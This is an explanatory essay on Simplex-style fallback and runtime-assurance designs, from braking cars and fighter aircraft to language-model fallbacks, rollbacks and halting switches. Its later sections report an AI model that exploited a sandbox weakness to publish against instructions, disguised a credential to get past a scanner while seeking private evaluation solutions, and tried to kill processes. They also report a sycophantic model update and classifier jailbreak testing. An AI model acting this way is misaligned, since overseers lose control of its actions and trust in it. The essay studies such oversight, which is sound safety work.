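In Simplex, the new software is the advanced controller, a capable but unverified policy that normally runs the system. The old software is the fallback controller, which is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe starting from any state in a recoverable set. At each step, a verified decision module checks whether the advanced controller's next action could take the system out of that set. If it could, the fallback controller acts instead.

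Sha returned to the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a program can sort a list with a fast, unverified routine, check the result, and use a slow, verified routine if the result is wrong. The check can wait until the fast routine has finished because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it. In a car, braking too late can cause a crash, so the decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent one.

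The design remains current. ASTM has published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

Simplex changes what the four premises are about. Premise 1 now concerns the fallback controller, which the update does not change. Premise 2 says that the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set, and premise 3 says that the decision module never lets the system leave that set. None of these three depends on the advanced controller's weights. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore says that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller, but still need some confidence in it.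 The guarantee covers only the harms that engineers have described as system states. For example, a delivery robot that may not stray more than a metre from its path can still stop on the path and block it.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, or 40 m at 20 m/s. The recoverable set therefore contains every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is larger than the stopping distance.

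The car can still stop within a 41 m gap, but the decision module cannot safely leave the advanced controller in charge for another 0.1-second cycle. In that time, the car could travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m, so the decision module must switch before the gap falls below 42.8 m.

The calculation allows for the worst action that the advanced controller can take, so safety does not depend on how that controller was trained. If an update made it accelerate toward every obstacle, the fallback would still brake in time on every approach, leaving the car safe but of little use.

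If ice on the road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 2.01 + 20.2²/5 = 83.6 m to stop. If the decision module still switches at 42.8 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13.6 m/s, even though every component worked as designed. Premise 4 has failed because the proof doesn't cover these conditions. Engineers could design for ice from the start, but the fallback would then take over at 84 m on dry roads too.

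### Computing the recoverable set in advance

The car has a simple formula for its stopping distance, but most systems do not. A common method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that always falls while the fallback is in control. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an object whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. The fallback sets the acceleration to −x − v, and the quantity

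V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

then falls at a rate of 0.2x² + 2v². The states in which V is at most 1 form an ellipse inside both limits. Since V cannot rise, an object that is in the ellipse when the fallback takes over will stay there, so the ellipse can serve as the recoverable set. The decision module then only has to calculate V for the next state. In Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013), the fallback also uses linear feedback of this kind, which creates a large stability region that the advanced controller has to stay within.

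The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.6, V is 1.26, so the decision module would not let the advanced controller enter that state, even though the fallback would stop the object at about x = 0.94 and bring it into the ellipse within a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that regions computed in advance can be much smaller than the true recoverable set, and that computing them may be intractable for systems with many variables.

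Engineers can also estimate the set by simulation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They simulated a standard path-following fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, or 1,190,700 runs in all. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m. They then tested two learned controllers on a track with sharp corners, one fully trained and one whose training they had deliberately cut short:

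| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained, alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained, with fallback | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained, with fallback | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |

Switching kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit, which neither could do alone. But both exceeded the computed figure of 0.681 m, and Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger excess to sharp turns that their simulations did not cover. Even a million simulations cannot prove that such a figure will hold, and here the gap between 0.681 m and 1 m happened to be larger than the error.

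On this track, switching to the fallback slowed the robot so much that it was hardly faster than with the fallback alone, so the learned controller brought little benefit. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.543 m/s with the fallback available and 0.544 m/s without it, because the decision module rarely intervened.

### Predicting the outcome at each step

The decision module can also do the simulation while the system is running. Before approving an action, it predicts the next state and simulates the fallback from there. It approves the action if the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a region already known to be safe. In the example of the moving object, this check would accept x = 0.8 and v = 0.6, which the ellipse rejects. Engineers need to prove only a small region safe in advance, but the computer has to finish each simulation in time,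 and prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation.

A single simulation also assumes an exact model of the system. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, given ranges for uncertain quantities such as friction and sensor error. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applied it to one-tenth-scale racing cars. Every 50 milliseconds, the program took up to about 25 milliseconds to compute boxes containing all the positions the car could reach in the next second if it held its current steering and throttle. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted position, a fallback controller took over. The learned controller regained control after its proposed actions had been safe for 1.5 seconds.

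They tested three advanced controllers in simulation, each in 12 settings with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of opponents. With five one-minute races per setting, the published rates correspond to these numbers of races with a collision:

| Advanced controller | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
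| Steers toward the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Switching to an unverified fallback can make a system less safe. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell with switching for all three controllers, but their figures show a rise for the gap-following one. With switching, it had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed with two opponents, a setting where it had none without switching. The fallback was an unverified, slower version of the same controller. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped near obstacles, while the opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it.

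The check was also weak because it tested only whether the advanced controller's action would cause a collision within a second, not whether the fallback could recover afterwards. Checking further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

Allowing for more uncertainty also reduced how often the neural network drove. When the car's position and physical parameters were known exactly, the network drove 80 percent of the time. This fell to 56 percent when the program allowed the parameters to vary by 25 percent, and to 38 percent when it allowed them to vary by 45 percent. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network drove only 1.6 percent of the time at the highest setting. A guarantee that covers ice, worn tyres and poor sensors may therefore mean that the learned controller rarely drives.

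### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Verifying a fallback controller is often the hardest part of the design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by having the decision module check each plan that the fallback produces. The system starts with a stored plan that is known to be safe forever, such as staying at rest. Each cycle then has these steps:

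1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this action and continues with a recovery.
3. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if it keeps the system safe indefinitely.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored plan remains.
5. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

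The system therefore always has a safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first action. This proves safety even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the decision module is correct and its model of the system is accurate. If a controller crashes or takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan and stays safe, provided the controller cannot disrupt the decision module.

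A decision module could keep the system safe simply by rejecting every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its actions are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

In the first case study, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived without a collision. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, and the required minimum was 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, checking a plan took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances to the motion.

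The second study used simulated F-16 fighters flying toward the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the module also avoided needless detours. The aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart and stayed closer to their direct routes, whereas the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart.

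In the largest test, 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, half a foot more than the 1,500-foot minimum. That margin depends on an exact simulation, and any real aircraft would deviate from its predicted path by more than half a foot. The simulation also ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but only about 3.7 times faster for 15 simulated one after another, so it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Longer plans would need faster or parallel computation, or the aircraft would have to keep following their stored plans.

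### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but a single mistake can end the mission. If control returns as soon as the system is back in the recoverable set, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out equipment or destabilise the system. Designers therefore often require a delay or a margin before control returns. The delivery robot waited 12.45 seconds, the longest its fallback took to return to the path in the simulations.

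In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the learned controller while the fallback is in control. They tested this on a simulated rover that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover must stay at least 0.41 m from any obstacle: 0.2 m to brake, a safety distance of 0.2 m, and 0.01 m to allow for gaps between the sensors. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

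While the fallback drives, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, and a program simulates what each would have done. The controller loses 20,000 points for an action that would have made the rover unrecoverable and gains 10,000 for reaching the target. The rover never carries out the penalised actions, so the controller can learn from its mistakes without causing an accident.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for an average of 156 steps in those runs, or about 16 seconds. Phan and colleagues tested the controller without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions, before and after the roughly 71,000 training updates it received during those runs. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Extending the original training by 3 million steps helped much less, perhaps because the retraining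 concentrated on situations where the controller had failed.

The same method worked on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can only switch off the pump and cannot remove insulin already given, so it has to act well before blood sugar drops too low. The researchers started with a deliberately undertrained controller, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs without the fallback, the controller reached an unrecoverable state in every run before retraining and in none afterwards.

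These updates had no limit on weight change or KL divergence, and the safety argument did not depend on one. But the argument does not make the retrained controller safe on its own; eight failures in 1,000 runs would be far too many for a rover without a fallback.

### Filters and shields that change single actions

Simplex replaces the advanced controller completely for a time. An action filter instead changes each unsafe action as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that solve a small optimisation problem at every step:

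minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖² over the permitted actions u,

where u_wanted is the advanced controller's proposal. A barrier condition defines the permitted actions by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set.

In the braking example, the car's margin is h = gap − v²/10. Suppose the filter lets h shrink by at most 100 percent of its current value per second. The highest permitted acceleration is then 5h/v − 5. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate at the full 2 m/s² when the gap is 68 m, but it may not accelerate at 60 m. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and fully at 40 m. The Simplex car would drive normally until the gap was close to 42.8 m and then brake fully. The filter gives a smoother ride, but it intervenes earlier and needs more computation. It also depends on the same assumption about the brakes, so it offers no more protection on ice.

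A "shield" is usually a similar device for systems with a limited number of states and actions, such as an agent in a grid world. The shield can look up the safe actions for each state.

Anisimov and colleagues object that both devices can hide an unsafe policy, and Phan and colleagues provide evidence for this from a simulated system that balances a pendulum. They trained controllers with a filter that replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the controllers learned only from the replacement. They then tested each controller without the filter from 1,000 starting positions. Every run ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers that were instead penalized for proposing unrecoverable actions completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The results were the same for two training algorithms, and replacing unsafe actions with random safe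 ones worked no better than using the fallback's.

The filtered controllers failed because they had learned only from the filter's corrections, not from their own mistakes. This matters if someone later removes the filter, copies the policy to a system without one, or changes the system so that the filter no longer works. An operator can reduce the risk by recording how often the filter or fallback intervenes. If the rate jumps after an update, the policy has probably become less safe, even if the system as a whole has had no accidents.

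### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, applies the same principle to a human pilot. The pilot is the advanced controller, and no one has to verify the pilot's decisions. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g.

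In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called repeatedly for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98 percent. One rescue cannot confirm that rate, but it shows that a fallback can work in service when the main controller, here the pilot, has failed completely.

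The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study to find that moment, pilots dove toward the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

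Auto GCAS therefore does not provide complete protection. The pilot can turn it off or interrupt a recovery, and it does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions prevent other accidents and keep pilots willing to use the system, but premise 3 does not hold in any of them.

### Limiting a neural network's authority in flight

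NASA tested a learning controller on a modified F-15, the NF-15B. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that in 2006 the neural network learned during flight and adjusted the aircraft's handling while the flight control system simulated failures. The network ran on a separate research computer. Limits and safety monitors on the flight-critical computers constrained the experimental system.

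Limiting how far a network can change a control command makes the safety argument independent of what the network learns. Suppose the network can move a control surface by at most 3 degrees from the position chosen by the ordinary control software. Engineers then have to show that the aircraft remains safe for every shift within that limit, but they do not have to examine the network's weights. They cannot assume safety from the limit alone, because even a small shift could be dangerous at high speed.

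A tight limit on the network's authority is harder to accept in the NASA project because the network was meant to help an aircraft survive damage. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a test in which the aircraft abruptly became less stable in pitch. A network with very little authority may be unable to compensate for serious damage. Switching to the ordinary software may not help either, because engineers verified it for an undamaged aircraft. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, raises this problem for Simplex in general. A physical failure can change how a system responds, so the original fallback and switching rule may no longer work. With the standard design, the learned controller may therefore be most useful when the guarantee behind it no longer holds. *RSimplex* proposes a modified architecture to handle software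 and physical failures together.

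## Fallbacks for language models

When the policy is a language model, an operator can fall back on a refusal, another model, an earlier version of the same model, or a halt. A refusal comes closest to the verified fallback of a Simplex architecture, but only if something outside the model decides when to refuse. Refusals that the model writes itself depend on weights that the next update will change. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on 100 harmless examples removed most of these refusals.

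### Refusing answers outside a fixed topic

Many operators want a language model to discuss only one subject, such as health. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, turn this wish into a guarantee that they call domain certification. Their algorithm, VALID, pairs the large model L that writes the answers with a small guide model G, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject. For each prompt x, it works as follows:

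1. L writes a candidate answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The program looks up L(y|x), the probability that L gave to this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives it without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a threshold that the operator sets, the program returns the answer.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed tries, the program returns a fixed refusal.

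On any one try, L writes the answer y with probability L(y|x). If the test accepts y, that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), because this is what the test requires. If the test rejects y, the user never sees it. With T tries, then,

probability of returning y, for any prompt ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This agrees with Emde and colleagues' theorem. The only exception, which the theorem omits, is the refusal message, because the system may return it every time.

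The large model does not appear on the right-hand side, so no update to it can raise the bound. An attacker might fine-tune L, or find a prompt, so that L is certain to write some forbidden text, but this also raises the ratio, so the test rejects the text. The method resembles the ratio cap of Cloete and colleagues, with a fixed guide in place of the base policy.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a model that gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic answer and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the guide's is 1 per token for the on-topic answer and 3.3 for the off-topic one, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts the first and rejects the second. With a single try, the probability of producing a given off-topic answer of 20 tokens is at most 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

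The proof requires the actual probability that L produces the answer. If the operator has L always choose its most likely token, the answer is certain and L(y|x) is 1. A program that used L's raw probabilities would accept answers it should reject, and the bound would fail. An update can make the system less useful without weakening the guarantee. If training makes L more confident, and it gives on-topic tokens a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the logarithm rises to 2.6 per token and the test starts to reject good answers.

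### What the certificate covers and costs

In their main experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to answer medical questions. They trained the guide, which had 184 million weights, first on about 200,000 medical questions and answers and then on Llama's own answers to such questions. At the threshold that best separated medical from non-medical answers, the guide rejected 99 percent of the non-medical answers and only 1 percent of the medical ones.

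A stronger certificate needs a stricter threshold. To bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every non-medical answer in the test set, the system had to reject 15 percent of the medical answers. The score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 percent to 66.7 percent when a question counted as correct only if the system's test also accepted the reference answer. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7 percent.

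Each bound applies to only one exact text, so it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a harmful answer has 30 places where either of two words would do. It has about a billion possible wordings, and if each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on the probability of producing any of them is 11 percent. With 34 such places, it exceeds 100 percent. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds over all forbidden answers, so they instead use the worst answer in a finite test set.

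This affects the bound they suggest to operators, which is about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so the figure is right for one particular text. If the forbidden set contains 1,000 texts and the operator wants at most one response a year from the whole set, the bound for each text has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹².

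A guarantee for a finite list is also easy to get in other ways. A fixed filter that checks only the answer and always rejects the listed texts reduces their probability to zero, whatever the prompt and however much the model changes. Rejecting forbidden answers that nobody listed is harder, because it depends on how well the guide generalises, which the operator can learn only by testing.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* that the original guides generalise poorly. On real chatbot conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical answers to get any bound below 1. The team replaced the guide with a pretrained language model of about a billion weights, trained on 20,000 medical answers and a similar number of others. One version learned to give low probability to non-medical answers. Another was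 a plain classifier whose score replaced G(y). The derivation allows this because it uses G(y) only as a fixed positive number.

The table gives scores on the same medical benchmark. The model without any guide scored 73.4 percent in the original tests and 72.5 percent in the later ones.

| Guide | Score with a bound of 10⁻⁵ | Score with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 66.7% | 47.7% |
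| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained language model | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two VALID rows differ greatly even though they use the same guide. One likely reason is that the later study used a broader set of forbidden answers, including chatbot conversations. A certificate depends on the worst answer in the set, so one difficult case can force a strict threshold on everything else.

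The classifier's benchmark score suggests that certification rejects almost no valid answers, but the benchmark tests reference answers, not answers that the model wrote. In a separate test at a fixed threshold, the classifier rejected 0.1 percent of valid reference answers and 8.6 percent of valid answers from the model. Users would see a rejection rate closer to 8.6 percent.

### Harm within the permitted topic

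A guide trained on medical text learns what medical answers look like, but dangerous medical answers look much the same as safe ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to medical questions and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. The original VALID guide would rank the true explanation above the false one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for an ordinary pretrained model with no training for the task and 92 percent for the classifier. This accuracy is useful for flagging answers for review, but far too low to support a claim that the system does not give false medical advice.

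Averaging over the length of the answer can also hide a single dangerous word. Emde and colleagues mention a meal planner that produced toxic recipes when users listed toxic ingredients. Suppose a recipe has 60 tokens, and 59 are ordinary, with a log ratio of 1 each. The other token is the name of a poison. L gives it a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 10⁻⁷, so its log ratio is about 20. The average is (59 + 20) / 60, or about 1.3, which is below a threshold of 2, so the recipe is accepted.

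The guide also evaluates the answer without the question. Emde and colleagues point out that a tax chatbot could therefore say "Once a year" when asked how often to shower, since that is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due. Showing the guide the prompt would help, but it would let an attacker influence the guide, and the bound would no longer hold for every prompt. They conclude that VALID probably cannot align a model, only stop it from answering on other subjects.

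### Passing the request to another model

Some companies send risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so that the user still gets an answer. The AI company Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the system tells the user about the switch.

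Anthropic measured missed attacks mainly by having people try to get past the classifiers. An external bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. These results show that the classifiers are hard to beat with known methods, but they don't measure the failure rate against new ones. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

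False alarms are harder to judge from the published figures. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of those requests were harmless. But the rate varied widely between users. At launch, the system deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have encountered the fallback constantly, while a novelist might never have seen it.

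Opus 4.8 has been tested, but there is no proof that its answers are safe. Anthropic's assessment found about the same low level of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8, the older model, is a safer choice for flagged requests mainly because it is less capable. Using it offers protection against users who want help with a cyberattack, but little against an alignment fault that both models share. In one of Anthropic's main cybersecurity evaluations, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive tasks, but the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the evaluation did not test the fallback.

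The fallback is not always automatic. Anthropic's developer guide tells customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 to configure the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* also advises them to plan for declined requests. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave differently when a classifier triggers. Anthropic has since kept the general design in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which pass a narrow set of risky requests to a less capable model or block them, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

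Switching makes the main model harder to evaluate, much as a shield can hide an unsafe policy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Hidden safeguards cause more trouble than visible ones. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. After researchers complained that this could distort their evaluations, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden change with a visible switch. Attackers may find a visible safeguard easier to probe, but evaluators can see which model answered.

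### Restoring an earlier version

An operator who keeps the old weights can undo an update by restoring them. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

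OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favourable results. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

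The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. To reduce the damage, they changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for around five days.

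Staff triggered the fallback on their own judgement, with no fixed threshold. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how often such monitoring misses a bad update or raises a false alarm, and one incident is too few to estimate either rate. The case shows that the method can fail at first and still work within days when the fault is obvious to millions of people. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would be much harder to notice this way.

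The restored model had more evidence behind it than the update, because many people had already used it, but nobody had verified it. Restoring a base model can at best make the safety claim as strong as it was before the update, and only if the conditions of use have not changed (premise 4). If attackers have found new jailbreaks since the old version was last used, or the operator has given the model new tools, its earlier record may no longer apply. Restoring the old weights also does not help anyone who has already acted on the faulty version's advice.

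### Halting the model

Halting a model requires a reliable way to cut it off, but no second model. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the delay. When a monitor decides to stop a job, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Because earlier permissions are cached, the refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect.

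If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the same software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. This resembles the stored safe plan of Mehmood and colleagues, since a fault in the switch leads to a stop. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, but not ChatGPT or its other products, for which OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw a model.

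Detecting when to halt a model is less certain than halting it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring that include probes of the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, automated investigations and human responders. OpenAI checks these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to evade them. Tests on recorded incidents can show whether a monitor would catch the same misbehaviour again, but they cannot measure how often it would miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet recognised.

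OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, adds that training runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. This trigger requires no judgement about what the model intends, because a program can check whether the system is connected, just as it can check a robot's position.

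The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system decides to intervene. An agent that issues a command every five seconds can issue seven more in that time, on top of whatever it did before the monitor detected a problem. Cutting off the model's output also may not stop a program the agent has already started. A halt can also leave things in a bad state, for example if an agent that is moving a database has deleted the old copy but not finished the new one.

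Engineers can test the switch thoroughly by ordering halts and timing them, which is much easier than testing a model. But a good switch does not prove that training is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Why there is no recoverable set

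The fallback in the braking example was safe because engineers knew the car's speed, the gap ahead and the worst the car could do in a tenth of a second. For a language model that talks to people and uses tools, nobody has a comparable list of quantities or a formula for predicting what happens next. The relevant state includes what users now believe, who has copied a file, and what other programs will do with a message.

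A halt or rollback cannot undo some actions, such as disclosing a secret. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public post on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries credited it. The harm was slight in this case, but a leaked password or dangerous recipe could not be made secret again either.

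Other harms build up over steps that each look acceptable. The same model tried to recover private solutions from an evaluation system. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and had the program join them later, so the complete credential never appeared in the text. A decision module that judged one action at a time could have approved every step.

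OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but in one missed case the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill in its part of the system, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. The replays could not reproduce the original behaviour exactly, and a small set of past failures cannot establish how well the monitor would catch new ones.

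A recoverable set is easier to define for a narrow tool. Suppose an agent can make payments, and a rule blocks any payment above $1,000. The agent could still send 50 payments of $900, or $45,000 in all. If the decision module instead caps the total at $5,000, the worst loss is known in advance, whatever an update does to the model. A delay can make some actions reversible. If outgoing emails wait two minutes and a halt takes up to 35 seconds, including the time to cancel the queue, the monitor has 85 seconds to detect a bad email.

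These limits protect only against actions that pass through them. The model that posted to GitHub had bypassed its sandbox, so a queue that relied on the sandbox would not have held the post.

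## How envelopes have failed in aircraft, rockets and cars

Engineers used envelopes and fallbacks long before they had neural networks to control, and investigators have documented several failures in detail. Of the systems below, only a family of adaptive controllers had a mathematical proof that later turned out not to apply. Engineers trusted the others because of analysis, testing or years of good service. The failures of these other systems show which assumptions engineers get wrong, and a proof has to make the same kinds of assumptions, though these failures are not evidence against proofs as such.

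### Software used outside its verified conditions

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system's software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

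The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The main computer processed a diagnostic message from the unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

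Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, judging that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anybody had checked this judgement against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

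Premise 4 failed because the conditions of use had changed from those the analysis covered. A limit on changes to the software would not have helped, since the software had hardly changed. The faulty routine aligned the unit before lift-off. Ariane 5 did not need it in flight, and it was due to switch itself off about ten seconds after the moment it failed.

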